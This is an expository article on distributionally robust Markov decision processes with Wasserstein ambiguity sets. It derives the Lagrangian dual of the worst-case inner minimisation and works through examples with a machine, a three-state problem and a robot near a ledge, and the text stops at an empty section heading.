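# The Lagrangian dual of Markov decision processes with Wasserstein uncertainty about the transition model

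## Planning when the transition probabilities are uncertain

Distributionally robust planning is a method for choosing actions when an agent knows only roughly how likely their consequences are. The agent starts from an estimated model, considers every model within a fixed distance of it, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. If the distance is the Wasserstein distance, the search for the worst model can be replaced by its Lagrangian dual, which is a search over a single non-negative number. This version combines two older subjects, Markov decision processes, which describe repeated decisions under chance, and optimal transport, which measures the work needed to turn one probability distribution into another.

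### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition law. In each period the agent observes the current state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The process then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the agent receives the reward $r(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action and not on the path that led there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind attaches one action to each state, but a policy may also randomise or take the whole history into account. The agent wants a large expected discounted sum of rewards,

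$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the largest such sum that any policy achieves from $s$.

A good action has to balance the reward it brings now against the position it leaves the agent in. The Bellman equation expresses that balance one period at a time:

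$$V(s)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

The unknown $V$ appears on both sides of the equation. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that, for finite sets of states and actions, the equation has exactly one solution, and that an agent who takes a maximising action in every state does at least as well as under any other policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones. The proof uses the fact that the right-hand side is a contraction, which means that substituting a guess for $V$ gives a result whose largest error is at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the guess. Repeating the substitution therefore converges to the true values from any starting point.

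A machine is either running or broken. While it runs, the agent can choose full speed, which earns 1 a day, or reduced speed, which earns 0.8. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken. If $\gamma=0.99$ and neither speed ever breaks the machine, running at full speed forever is worth $1/(1-0.99)=100$ and running at reduced speed forever is worth 80.

### When the estimate is wrong

The transition law is usually estimated from data. Suppose the agent has watched the machine run at full speed for fifty days without a breakdown, and so estimates the daily probability of a breakdown as zero. If the true probability is 0.02, there is still about a 36% chance of seeing no breakdown in fifty days. Running at full speed forever is then worth $1/(1-0.99\times0.98)$, or about 34, which is two thirds less than the agent's estimate. If reduced speed really is safe, this error of two percentage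 points in one transition probability also reverses the ranking of the actions.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. More data would reduce the sampling error, but it would not help if the true probabilities change between estimation and use. Markets can change this way in financial crises, which Neufeld, Sester and Šikić (2023) give in *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty* as a reason to plan for adverse probability laws.

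Call the estimate $\hat P$ the nominal model. Around it the agent draws an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ of transition laws to guard against (much of the literature on robust decision processes, Grand-Clément's notes included, says "uncertainty set"). The robust problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

If the true law lies in $\mathcal P$, the policy that solves this problem earns at least the optimal max-min value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, builds $\mathcal P$ from observed histories as a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$, so the guarantee holds with at least that probability. This protection can lower the return when the estimate is right. An agent who runs the machine slowly for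 fear of a breakdown then earns 80 instead of a possible 100.

For an arbitrary set $\mathcal P$ the problem is intractable, even with the policy fixed. Grand-Clément shows this with an example in which the agent has no choices. The states are the $n$ vertices of a graph, and the process moves only along its edges. Only the starting vertex gives a reward, so the worst transition law keeps the process away from that vertex as long as possible. $\mathcal P$ is the set of transition matrices that use only those edges and whose rows and columns each sum to one. The lowest return over $\mathcal P$ equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if and only if the graph has a tour that visits every vertex exactly once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard. The column sums make the problem hard because they tie the probabilities out of one state to those out of all the others.

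### One minimisation per state and action

An ambiguity set is rectangular by state-action pair if it is a product $\mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal P_{sa}$. Each pair has its own set of next-state laws, and a choice for one pair places no restriction on the choice for another. A sum over actions then splits into separate problems, since each term involves only its own law:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}_{P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[r+\gamma W]=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\min_{Q\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r+\gamma W].$$

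Let $W$ be the function for which the right-hand side equals $W(s)$ in every state. Under any law in $\mathcal P$, one period followed by a final payment of $W$ yields at least $W(s)$. Repeat the step, and the whole trajectory yields at least $W(s)$. The bound is exact, because the one-period minimisers, collected over all pairs, themselves form a member of $\mathcal P$. So the worst case over trajectories is a worst case over single steps, and the best policy satisfies the robust Bellman equation

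$$V(s)=\max_a\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

Grand-Clément traces the model to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Its modern theory, robust dynamic programming, comes from two works of 2005. Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* attaches a set of conditional laws to each state-action pair and proves that under rectangularity all the main results of dynamic programming have robust counterparts. Nilim and El Ghaoui reached the same recursion independently. Their short conference version, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, so the agent takes a minimum and the worst case is a maximum. They also show that in the discounted infinite-horizon problem it makes no difference whether the adverse law stays fixed or changes from period to period.

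Neufeld and colleagues extend the one-step principle to continuous state spaces. They require, among other things, that the set of transition laws for each state-action pair be compact and vary continuously with the pair, and they verify both properties for Wasserstein balls.

Rectangularity can be too pessimistic because, when a single hidden cause moves several probabilities together, the product set includes combinations that the cause could never produce. This is one reason to use sets that couple actions or stages. But the assumption is hard to drop. Grand-Clément proves that a compact uncertainty set has, for every reward function and discount factor, a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting distribution only if the set's convex hull is rectangular by state-action pair.

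### Measuring distance between laws

What remains is the shape of each $\mathcal P_{sa}$. A coupling of two laws $\hat P$ and $P$ is a joint distribution $\Gamma$ whose marginals are $\hat P$ and $P$. It reads as a moving plan, in which $\Gamma(x,y)$ is the amount of probability that goes from $x$ to $y$. A transport cost $c(x,y)\ge0$, with $c(x,x)=0$, gives the price of moving one unit from $x$ to $y$, and the cheapest plan costs

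$$\mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P,P)=\inf_{\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Gamma}[c(x,y)].$$

If $c(x,y)=d(x,y)^p$ for a distance $d$ and a power $p\ge1$, the $p$-th root of the transport cost is the $p$-Wasserstein distance $W_p$. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\hat P$ contains every law $P$ with $W_p(\hat P,P)\le\varepsilon$, or equivalently, every law whose transport cost from $\hat P$ is at most the budget $\rho=\varepsilon^p$.

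Suppose $\hat P$ puts probability ½ on each of the points 0 and 1 of a line, and $P$ puts ½ on each of 1 and 3. One transport plan leaves the probability at 1 in place and moves the other half from 0 to 3. Another moves both halves, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 3. At $p=1$, the probability-weighted distance is 1.5 under both plans, so $W_1=1.5$. Higher powers penalise long moves more. At $p=2$, the probability-weighted squared distance is 4.5 under the first plan and 2.5 under the second, so the second plan is better and $W_2=\sqrt{2.5}\approx1.58$.

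The main alternative is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\big(P(s')/\hat P(s')\big)$, which compares two laws state by state and ignores the distance between states. If $P$ gives any probability to a state that $\hat P$ rules out, the divergence is infinite. In the machine example, the fifty clean days gave a nominal law with all its probability on "running", so a Kullback-Leibler ball of any finite radius around it contains only that law. An agent that planned against the entire ball would still choose full speed. If the distance between "running" and "broken" is 1, a $W_1$ ball of radius 0.02 includes the true law. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, give a simpler example with two laws, each concentrated on a different point. $W_1$ is then the distance between the points, while the divergence is infinite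 however close they are.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also use the reverse divergence, $D(f\,\|\,P)$, where $f$ holds the observed transition frequencies. The set of laws with a small reverse divergence is the classical likelihood region, and it includes laws that give probability to states absent from the data. For example, the true law of the machine has $D(f\,\|\,P)=-\log0.98\approx0.02$. But like the forward divergence, the reverse divergence ignores the distance between states. It treats two unobserved next states the same even if one is right beside an observed state and the other is at the far end of the space, so how the worst law distributes probability among unobserved states depends only on their payoffs.

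Kullback-Leibler sets make sense when the next states form a short list, the agent has transition counts for them, and a zero in the nominal distribution reflects a real impossibility, such as an illegal move in a game. These sets have a clear statistical meaning and require little computation. With $n$ states, Nilim and El Ghaoui solve each inner minimisation (a maximisation in their formulation) by bisection, in time that grows like $n$ times a logarithm of the required accuracy.

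Wasserstein balls suit states that have positions, such as temperatures, prices or joint angles. Samples of a continuous quantity rarely repeat, so an empirical law assigns zero probability to almost every state, and the likely errors are small displacements. The usefulness of the ball then depends on the cost $c$, which Zhu and colleagues stress is a modelling decision. A navigation task might call for path length, and a manipulation task for distance between arm configurations. A straight-line cost that ignores a wall assigns a low cost to moving probability to the other side.

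There is some evidence that robust planning improves results. Neufeld and colleagues trained portfolio strategies on S&P 500 data with a Wasserstein ball around the empirical law of returns, and these strategies beat comparable non-robust ones in volatile and falling markets. One would expect robustness to help in those conditions, so the result does not show how much return it sacrifices in calm years.

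### From infinitely many laws to one number

Every evaluation of the robust Bellman equation with Wasserstein balls contains, for each state and action, the inner minimisation

$$\inf_{P:\ \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_P[h],\qquad h(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s').$$

Unless the budget is zero or the state space trivial, the ball holds infinitely many laws. With $n$ possible next states the search is at least a linear program, though one with up to $n^2$ unknowns (the entries of the coupling), to be solved again for every pair at every iteration. On a continuous state space the unknown is an entire probability distribution, and no finite list of numbers describes it. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) remarks that such a problem looks computationally intractable, and then reduces it to an optimisation over one variable. For payoffs, the reduction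 is

$$\inf_{P:\ \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[h]\;=\;\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat P}\Big[\inf_{s'}\big(h(s')+\lambda\,c(\hat s,s')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

(That paper works with losses, so its worst case is a supremum, its multiplier problem an infimum, and the signs in front of $\lambda$ are reversed.)

For a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, the dual replaces each next state $\hat s$ that the nominal law can produce with the state $s'$ that minimizes payoff plus transport penalty. The average of these minima under the nominal law penalizes all transport, including the amount $\rho$ that the ball allows, so the dual subtracts $\lambda\rho$. It then maximizes the total over $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, every nominal state moves to the worst state available, and the total is the lowest payoff anywhere. When $\lambda$ is very large,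 states hardly move, and the total is close to the nominal expectation minus a large $\lambda\rho$. The best $\lambda$ lies between these extremes, or at zero when $\rho$ is large enough to move every nominal state to the worst state.

For the machine, suppose $\rho=0.02$, only the full-speed transition law is uncertain, and the trial value is $V(\text{running})=80$. At full speed, $h(\text{running})=1+0.99\times80=80.2$ and $h(\text{broken})=1$, so the expression in braces is $-0.02\lambda+\min(80.2,\ 1+\lambda)$. Its maximum is 78.616, at $\lambda=79.2$. Moving 0.02 of probability to "broken" directly gives the same number, $0.98\times80.2+0.02\times1$. Reduced speed yields $0.8+0.99\times80=80$, which is higher and equals the trial value, so the robust agent runs the machine slowly and $V(\text{running})=80$ is correct.

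For finite state spaces, the identity is a case of linear programming duality. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves it on more general spaces for any transport cost, measurable payoff and nominal law, subject to a measurability requirement that allows the infimum over $s'$ to be moved inside the expectation.

Inside the robust Bellman equation the dual has a further advantage. The agent maximises over actions and the multiplier problem is a maximisation too, so the max-min over actions and laws becomes a joint maximisation over an action and a number:

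$$V(s)=\max_a\ \sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\inf_{s'}\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')+\lambda\,c(\hat s,s')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) uses the same scalar maximisation at each step of a finite-horizon problem and derives formulas from it for improving randomised policies by gradient steps.

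## A three-state problem solved by hand

On a finite state space, the dual follows from ordinary linear programming, and three states are enough to show every step. Suppose an action leads to state 0, 1 or 2, and let the distance between states $x$ and $y$ be $|x-y|$. The action earns no immediate reward, so the payoffs are the discounted values of the next states, $h=(0,4,10)$. Under the nominal distribution $\hat P=(0.2,0.3,0.5)$, the expected payoff is $0.3\times4+0.5\times10=6.2$. The problem is to find the lowest expected payoff over all distributions within 1-Wasserstein distance $\rho=0.3$ of $\hat P$.

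Moving probability from state 2 to state 1 lowers the expected payoff by 6 per unit of transport cost. Moving it from 1 to 0 lowers the payoff by 4 per unit, and moving it from 2 to 0 lowers it by 10 over a distance of 2, or 5 per unit. A good guess for the worst case is therefore to use the whole budget to move probability from 2 to 1, which gives the law $(0.2,0.6,0.2)$ and an expected payoff of $0.6\times4+0.2\times10=4.4$. The dual can show that no other law in the ball, including those reached by combining moves, has a lower expected payoff.

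### The linear program over couplings

Take $n$ states, and write $\hat p_i$ for the nominal probability of state $i$, $h_j$ for the payoff at state $j$ and $c_{ij}$ for the cost of moving a unit from $i$ to $j$. A law $P$ lies in the Wasserstein ball if the cheapest coupling of $\hat P$ and $P$ costs at most $\rho$, which is the same as saying that at least one coupling does. So the search can run over couplings directly. Let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the amount of probability that goes from $i$ to $j$. The column sums of $\Gamma$ then give the law $P$, and the inner minimisation becomes

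$$\min_{\Gamma\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}h_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=\hat p_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\Gamma_{ij}\le\rho.$$

The row constraints require all the probability at $i$ to go somewhere, possibly back to $i$. Nothing constrains the column sums, because $P$ is free. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) gives this program and its dual for finite spaces. It maximises an expected cost, so its signs are opposite to those here.

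Only the budget links one row to another. To separate the rows, drop the budget as a hard limit and charge a price $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit of transport above it:

$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}h_j+\lambda\Big(\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\Gamma_{ij}-\rho\Big)=-\lambda\rho+\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,(h_j+\lambda c_{ij}).$$

Now minimise over $\Gamma$ with only the row constraints in force. Each row is a small problem of its own, in which $\hat p_i$ units of probability have to go to destinations with unit prices $h_j+\lambda c_{ij}$. Sending all of it to the cheapest destination is optimal, so the minimum is

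$$g(\lambda)=-\lambda\rho+\sum_i\hat p_i\,\min_j\,(h_j+\lambda c_{ij}).$$

This is the expression that the dual maximises over $\lambda$.

### Every multiplier gives a lower bound

Take any $\lambda\ge0$ and any coupling that respects the budget. Its transport cost minus $\rho$ is zero or negative, so adding $\lambda$ times that difference cannot raise the total. Minimising over couplings cannot raise it either. Hence

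$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}h_j\ \ge\ -\lambda\rho+\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}(h_j+\lambda c_{ij})\ \ge\ g(\lambda).$$

The left side can be the payoff under any law in the ball, including the worst one, so $g(\lambda)$ never exceeds the worst-case value. This result, called weak duality, does not depend on the number of states, and Gao and Kleywegt prove it for much more general spaces.

As a result, an agent who stops the search for $\lambda$ early gets a worst-case value that is either exact or too low. If the agent searches over laws instead, it may overestimate the worst-case value, because the worst law found so far may not be the worst in the ball.

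The pessimism also stays bounded when the agent repeats the calculation in the robust Bellman equation. Raising the values of the next states never lowers the result of a backup, so backing up lower bounds gives lower bounds. If each inner minimisation is too low by at most $\delta$, the final values are too low by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step can still grow to 1.

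For equality, give each row constraint a multiplier $u_i$ as well. The dual linear program is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0,\,u}\ -\lambda\rho+\sum_i\hat p_iu_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i\le h_j+\lambda c_{ij}\ \text{ for all } i,j.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the best $u_i$ is the largest one allowed, $\min_j(h_j+\lambda c_{ij})$, which turns the objective into $g(\lambda)$. If a linear program has an optimal solution, its dual has the same optimal value. The program over couplings has an optimal solution because leaving all probability in place satisfies the constraints and no entry of $\Gamma$ can exceed 1. The highest value of $g$ therefore equals the worst-case value, which is strong duality. *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and Honorio, 2023) uses the same argument, again for a maximum expected cost. Strong duality needs further conditions when the state space is infinite.

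### The dual function of the example

At state 0 the payoff is already the lowest, so probability there stays put at any price. At state 1 the choice is between staying, for 4, and moving to 0, for $\lambda$. At state 2 the three options cost 10, $4+\lambda$ and $2\lambda$. The cheapest destinations change at $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=6$:

| Multiplier | From state 1 | From state 2 | Transport cost of these moves | $g(\lambda)$ |
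|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | to 0 | to 0 | 1.3 | $\lambda$ |
| 4 to 6 | stays | to 1 | 0.5 | $3.2+0.2\lambda$ |
| above 6 | stays | stays | 0 | $6.2-0.3\lambda$ |

The function $g$ rises to 4.4 at $\lambda=6$ and then falls. Since $g(6)$ is a lower bound on the payoff of every law in the ball, and the law $(0.2,0.6,0.2)$ has exactly this payoff, the guess was right. Other multipliers give weaker bounds, such as 4.2 at $\lambda=5$ and 3.8 at $\lambda=8$.

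The slope of $g$ is the transport cost of the chosen moves minus the budget. It is 1 on the first stretch, 0.2 on the second and $-0.3$ on the last. The agent should raise a trial $\lambda$ if the transport cost of the moves chosen there exceeds the budget of 0.3, and lower it if the cost is less.

### The multiplier as a price

The best multiplier, 6, is the loss in worst-case payoff per unit of extra budget. Raising $\rho$ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the worst case by 0.6, from 4.4 to 3.8. Over the full range of budgets the worst-case value is

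$$v(\rho)=\begin{cases}6.2-6\rho, & 0\le\rho\le0.5,\\ 5.2-4\rho, & 0.5\le\rho\le1.3,\\ 0, & \rho\ge1.3.\end{cases}$$

Up to a budget of $\rho=0.5$, the worst-case distribution moves probability from state 2 to state 1, and the expected payoff falls by 6 per unit of budget. At $\rho=0.5$, state 2 is empty and state 1 holds 0.8. As the budget grows further, the distribution moves that 0.8 to state 0, and the payoff falls by 4 per unit until state 0 holds all the probability at $\rho=1.3$. Beyond that, more budget has no effect and the optimal multiplier is zero. At $\rho=0.5$, every $\lambda$ between 4 and 6 is optimal, so the worst-case payoff is not differentiable there, which matters for methods that use derivatives.

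In general, as in this example, the worst-case value falls fastest over the first units of budget. The dual expression is linear in $\rho$ for each fixed $\lambda$, so its maximum over $\lambda$ is convex in $\rho$. A modest allowance for error can therefore remove much of an action's advantage. When the transport cost is a distance to the power $p$, the budget is $\rho=\varepsilon^p$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius. The optimal $\lambda$ is the rate at which the value falls as $\rho$ increases, so the rate with respect to $\varepsilon$ is $\lambda p\,\varepsilon^{p-1}$.

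Probability sometimes skips a neighbouring state. If state 1 were worth 7 instead of 4, moving probability from 2 to 1 would lose only 3 per unit of transport cost, while moving it from 1 to 0 would lose 7 and moving it from 2 directly to 0 would lose 5. To reach the worst law, we would first empty state 1 and then move probability from 2 directly to 0. The minimum over destinations accounts for this because, from state 2, $7+\lambda$ is never below both 10 and $2\lambda$.

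The transport cost matters just as much. With the original payoffs, suppose every move costs 1, whatever the distance. The Wasserstein distance is then the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move. Gao and Kleywegt suggest this cost for cases where the size of a displacement does not matter, but warn that the resulting decisions are rather conservative. In the example, a budget of 0.3 is now enough to move 0.3 of probability from state 2 directly to state 0, and the worst-case payoff drops from 4.4 to 3.2.

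### A safer action

The agent now has a second action, which pays an immediate reward of 1.7 and, according to the nominal model, always leads to state 1. Its nominal payoff is $1.7+4=5.7$, less than the 6.2 of the risky action, so an agent who trusts the nominal model chooses the risky action.

The same budget of 0.3 applies to the safe action. Its payoffs at the three next states are 1.7, 5.7 and 11.7, and its dual function is $-0.3\lambda+\min(5.7,\,1.7+\lambda)$, which peaks at $\lambda=4$ with a value of 4.5. In the worst case, 0.3 of probability moves from state 1 to state 0, which lowers the expected payoff by 1.2. The risky action guarantees only 4.4, so the robust agent prefers the safe one.

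The two actions have the same payoff at $\rho=0.25$, where $6.2-6\rho=5.7-4\rho$. The risky action is better below that budget, and the safe action is better above it. The safe action becomes better because its payoff falls more slowly as the budget grows, even though the same amount of error could affect both actions.

Each action needs its own multiplier. If the agent used $\lambda=6$ for both, the risky action would score 4.4 and the safe one $-1.8+5.7=3.9$, so the agent would choose the risky action. Both scores are valid lower bounds by weak duality, but the risky action's score is exact while the safe action's is 0.6 too low. Such errors can change the ranking of actions when they are larger for some actions than for others. The agent is still guaranteed the 4.4 it computed, which is 0.1 less than the safe action's exact score of 4.5.

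### Why no models are enumerated

A direct search would list candidate laws, keep those in the ball and compare their payoffs. With probabilities in steps of 0.01, there are 5,151 laws on three states and about $4.7\times10^{13}$ on eleven, and the search would have to compute the transport cost for each one. The worst law might still lie between grid points.

A linear objective over a set with flat sides reaches its minimum at a corner, so only the corners need checking. On a finite state space, the set of allowed laws has finitely many corners. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* uses this fact to write the robust objective as the minimum of finitely many smooth functions of the policy, one for each selection of corner laws. The number of candidates can still be very large. There are $n^n$ plans that send all the probability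 at each state to a single destination, which is 27 for three states and about $2.9\times10^{11}$ for eleven, before the budget rules any out and before counting plans that divide the probability at some state.

The shared budget makes each state's best destination depend on how much of the budget the other states use, so a direct search covers $n^n$ combinations. Fixing the multiplier $\lambda$ removes this dependence. Each state can then take the destination that minimizes its own term in the Lagrangian, which requires only $n$ searches through $n$ destinations. One evaluation of $g$ therefore takes $n^2$ comparisons, or 121 for eleven states.

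We now maximise $g$ over the single number $\lambda$. Because $g$ is concave and piecewise linear, bisection works. *Distributionally Robust Airport Ground Holding Problem under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2023), which concerns delaying flights before departure, reduces the dual of its discrete worst-case problem to such a function and finds the best multiplier by bisection to a preset tolerance. (That problem maximises a cost, so its function is convex and is minimised instead.) In the three-state example, start with the interval from 0 to 10. At $\lambda=5$ the chosen moves have a transport cost of 0.5, which is over budget, so the best multiplier is higher. At $\lambda=7.5$ nothing moves, so the best multiplier is lower. After ten halvings the interval is about 0.01 wide and contains the best multiplier, 6, and the value of $g$ at either end is within 0.003 of its maximum.

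A general linear-programming solver would not list the laws either, but it would have to handle all the entries of the coupling together.

### Recovering the worst law

The dual gives the worst-case value first, but the agent may also want the law that attains it, for example to simulate the policy under that law. An optimal coupling sends mass only to destinations that minimise the penalised payoff at the best multiplier. If it used any other destination, its penalised payoff would exceed $g(\lambda)$, and the two inequalities in the proof of weak duality could not both be equalities. The same argument shows that the coupling uses the whole budget when the best multiplier is positive.

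At $\lambda=6$, staying is the only minimizer for states 0 and 1. State 2 has two minimizers, because staying gives 10 and moving to state 1 also gives $4+6=10$. If all of its 0.5 mass stayed, the budget would go unused and the payoff would be 6.2. If all of it moved, the payoff would be 3.2, but the transport cost would be 0.5 and the law would lie outside the ball. Using the budget exactly requires moving 0.3 and leaving 0.2 in place, which gives $(0.2,0.6,0.2)$ again.

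Even with more states, some optimal solution splits the probability of at most one state. Wang and colleagues show this by counting constraints. The program over couplings has $n$ row constraints and one budget constraint, and a linear program with $n+1$ constraints has an optimal solution with at most $n+1$ non-zero entries. Every state with positive nominal probability needs at least one entry, so at most one state can have two. In the example, the four non-zero entries are 0.2 staying at 0, 0.3 staying at 1, 0.2 staying at 2, and 0.3 moving from 2 to 1.

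Gao and Kleywegt prove the same structure in a different way and illustrate it with the probability of staying inside a region. The payoff is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and the nominal distribution gives each sample equal weight. The worst-case distribution moves samples out of the region, starting with those nearest the boundary, until the remaining budget is too small to move the next sample's full weight. It then moves only part of that weight.

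Because of the split, a small error in the multiplier in a numerical solution gives a nearly correct dual value but the wrong law. At $\lambda=5.9$ the dual value is 4.38, but the minimizing destinations form the law $(0.2,0.8,0)$, which is outside the ball. At $\lambda=6.1$ the value is 4.37, and the minimizing destinations leave the nominal law unchanged. Mixing the two laws with weights 0.6 and 0.4 makes the average transport cost equal the budget and gives exactly the worst law.

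### The Lipschitz bound and regularisation

Weak duality also gives a bound that needs no search over $\lambda$. Let $p=1$, so that the transport cost is a distance, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $h$, the largest ratio of a difference in payoff to the distance between the two states. Set $\lambda=L$. A move from $i$ to $j$ then lowers the payoff by at most $Lc_{ij}$ and adds a penalty of exactly $Lc_{ij}$. No move is better than staying, so the inner minimum at each state is the state's own payoff, and

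$$\inf_{P:\ W_1(\hat P,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[h]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[h]-L\rho.$$

Gao and Kleywegt obtain the same bound from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem. By this theorem, the $W_1$ distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the expectations of any 1-Lipschitz function under them.

In the example, the steepest slope is $L=6$, between states 1 and 2, so the bound is $6.2-6\rho$. The bound is exact up to $\rho=0.5$; at $\rho=0.3$, for instance, it gives 4.4. At $\rho=1$ it gives 0.2, while the true worst case is 1.2. The bound is too low there because it applies the steepest slope to all transported probability, even after state 2 is empty. From about $\rho=1.03$ the bound is negative, although no state has a negative payoff.

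The formula resembles regularisation, which in statistics means subtracting a penalty from a measure of fit (or adding one to a measure of error) so that the result depends less on chance features of the data. Here the penalty is the budget times the steepness of the payoff. In some problems, guarding against the worst case is exactly equivalent to regularisation. If the payoff is a linear function $w\cdot z$ of a vector $z$ that can take any value, its Lipschitz constant is the dual norm of $w$, the largest value of $w\cdot z$ over vectors $z$ of length 1. Shifting every nominal point by $\rho$ in the most damaging direction lowers the payoff by exactly $\rho$ times this norm. Gao and Kleywegt give a result of this form for linear costs.

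Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, carry the idea over to Markov decision processes. Their ball contains distributions over whole transition models, not distributions over next states. Each of $n$ observed episodes gives one estimated model $\hat p_i$, and the centre of the ball puts weight $1/n$ on each of these estimates. The cost of moving from one model to another is a norm of their difference. For any policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$, the worst-case expected value over a ball of radius $\alpha$ is at least

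$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v^\pi_{\hat p_i}(s)-\kappa^\pi_s\,\alpha,\qquad 0\le\kappa^\pi_s\le\frac{\beta\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $v^\pi_{\hat p_i}(s)$ is the ordinary value of the policy under the $i$-th model, $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards and $\beta$ is a non-negative constant.

The proof begins like the derivation above. Derman and Mannor attach a multiplier to the radius constraint and swap the minimum and maximum, which gives a lower bound by weak duality. This leaves, for each episode $i$, a minimum over models $p$ of the value plus a transport penalty, $v^\pi_p(s)+\lambda\|p-\hat p_i\|$. The coefficient $\kappa^\pi_s$ plays the role of $L$. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) restates the theorem and compares it with the dual-norm penalties derived there for other learning problems.

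Derman and Mannor treat the bound as a practical procedure. The agent evaluates the policy by standard methods under each estimated model, averages the results and subtracts the penalty, without solving a robust problem. They also give a radius at which, with high probability, the robust policy performs at least as well on new models as its computed worst case. With $m>2$ state-action pairs, this radius shrinks slowly, like the number of observations to the power $-1/m$, so with three states and two actions, halving it takes 64 times as much data.

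The result is an inequality, and Derman and Mannor leave its tightness to future work. The general limit on $\kappa^\pi_s$ can be very loose. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=1$, all values lie between $-100$ and 100, but the penalty can be as large as $9{,}900\,\alpha$, so beyond a radius of about 0.02 the bound is below the lowest possible value.

Subtracting that limit cannot change which policy the agent chooses, because the limit is the same for every policy and lowers all the scores equally. The agent gets a guarantee for the policy it would have chosen anyway. The same thing happens in the three-state problem if the agent subtracts $6\rho$ from the scores of both actions. At $\rho=0.3$ the risky action scores 4.4 and the safe action 3.9, so the agent still chooses the risky action. To reverse the choice, the penalty has to reflect how steeply the payoff falls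 from the states that each action reaches. From state 1 that slope is 4, which gives the safe action its correct value of 4.5. In Derman and Mannor's theorem, only the finer coefficient $\kappa^\pi_s$, which depends on the policy, could change the choice in this way.

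## General state spaces: the proof and the conditions for equality

On a continuous state space, a coupling cannot be written as a finite table of numbers, so the duality theorem for linear programs does not apply. Zhang and colleagues prove the identity in this setting using little more than the theory of convex functions of one variable. They maximise an expected loss $f$, and setting $f=-h$ turns their proof into the one below for the lowest expected payoff.

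Suppose a robot is moving near a ledge. Its next position is $s$ metres from the ledge, and under the nominal model $s$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The payoff is 1 if $s>0$, and 0 if the robot reaches the ledge or goes over it, so the expected payoff is the probability that the robot stays clear. The transport cost is distance, so a budget of $\rho$ allows an average displacement of up to $\rho$ metres. The worst case moves the positions nearest the ledge onto it. Moving every position up to $q$ uses $\int_0^q s\,ds=q^2/2$ of the budget, so the budget runs out at $q=\sqrt{2\rho}$. The worst-case value is therefore $1-\sqrt{2\rho}$ for budgets up to ½, and 0 beyond. At $\rho=0.02$, the worst-case probability that the robot stays clear is 0.8.

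On a general state space, the proof requires a measurable payoff $h$ whose nominal expectation is not $+\infty$, and a measurable transport cost $c\ge0$ with $c(x,x)=0$. A function is measurable if, for every level, the laws assign a probability to the set where the function lies below that level. The cost of a move may be infinite, which forbids the move.

### The worst-case value is convex in the budget

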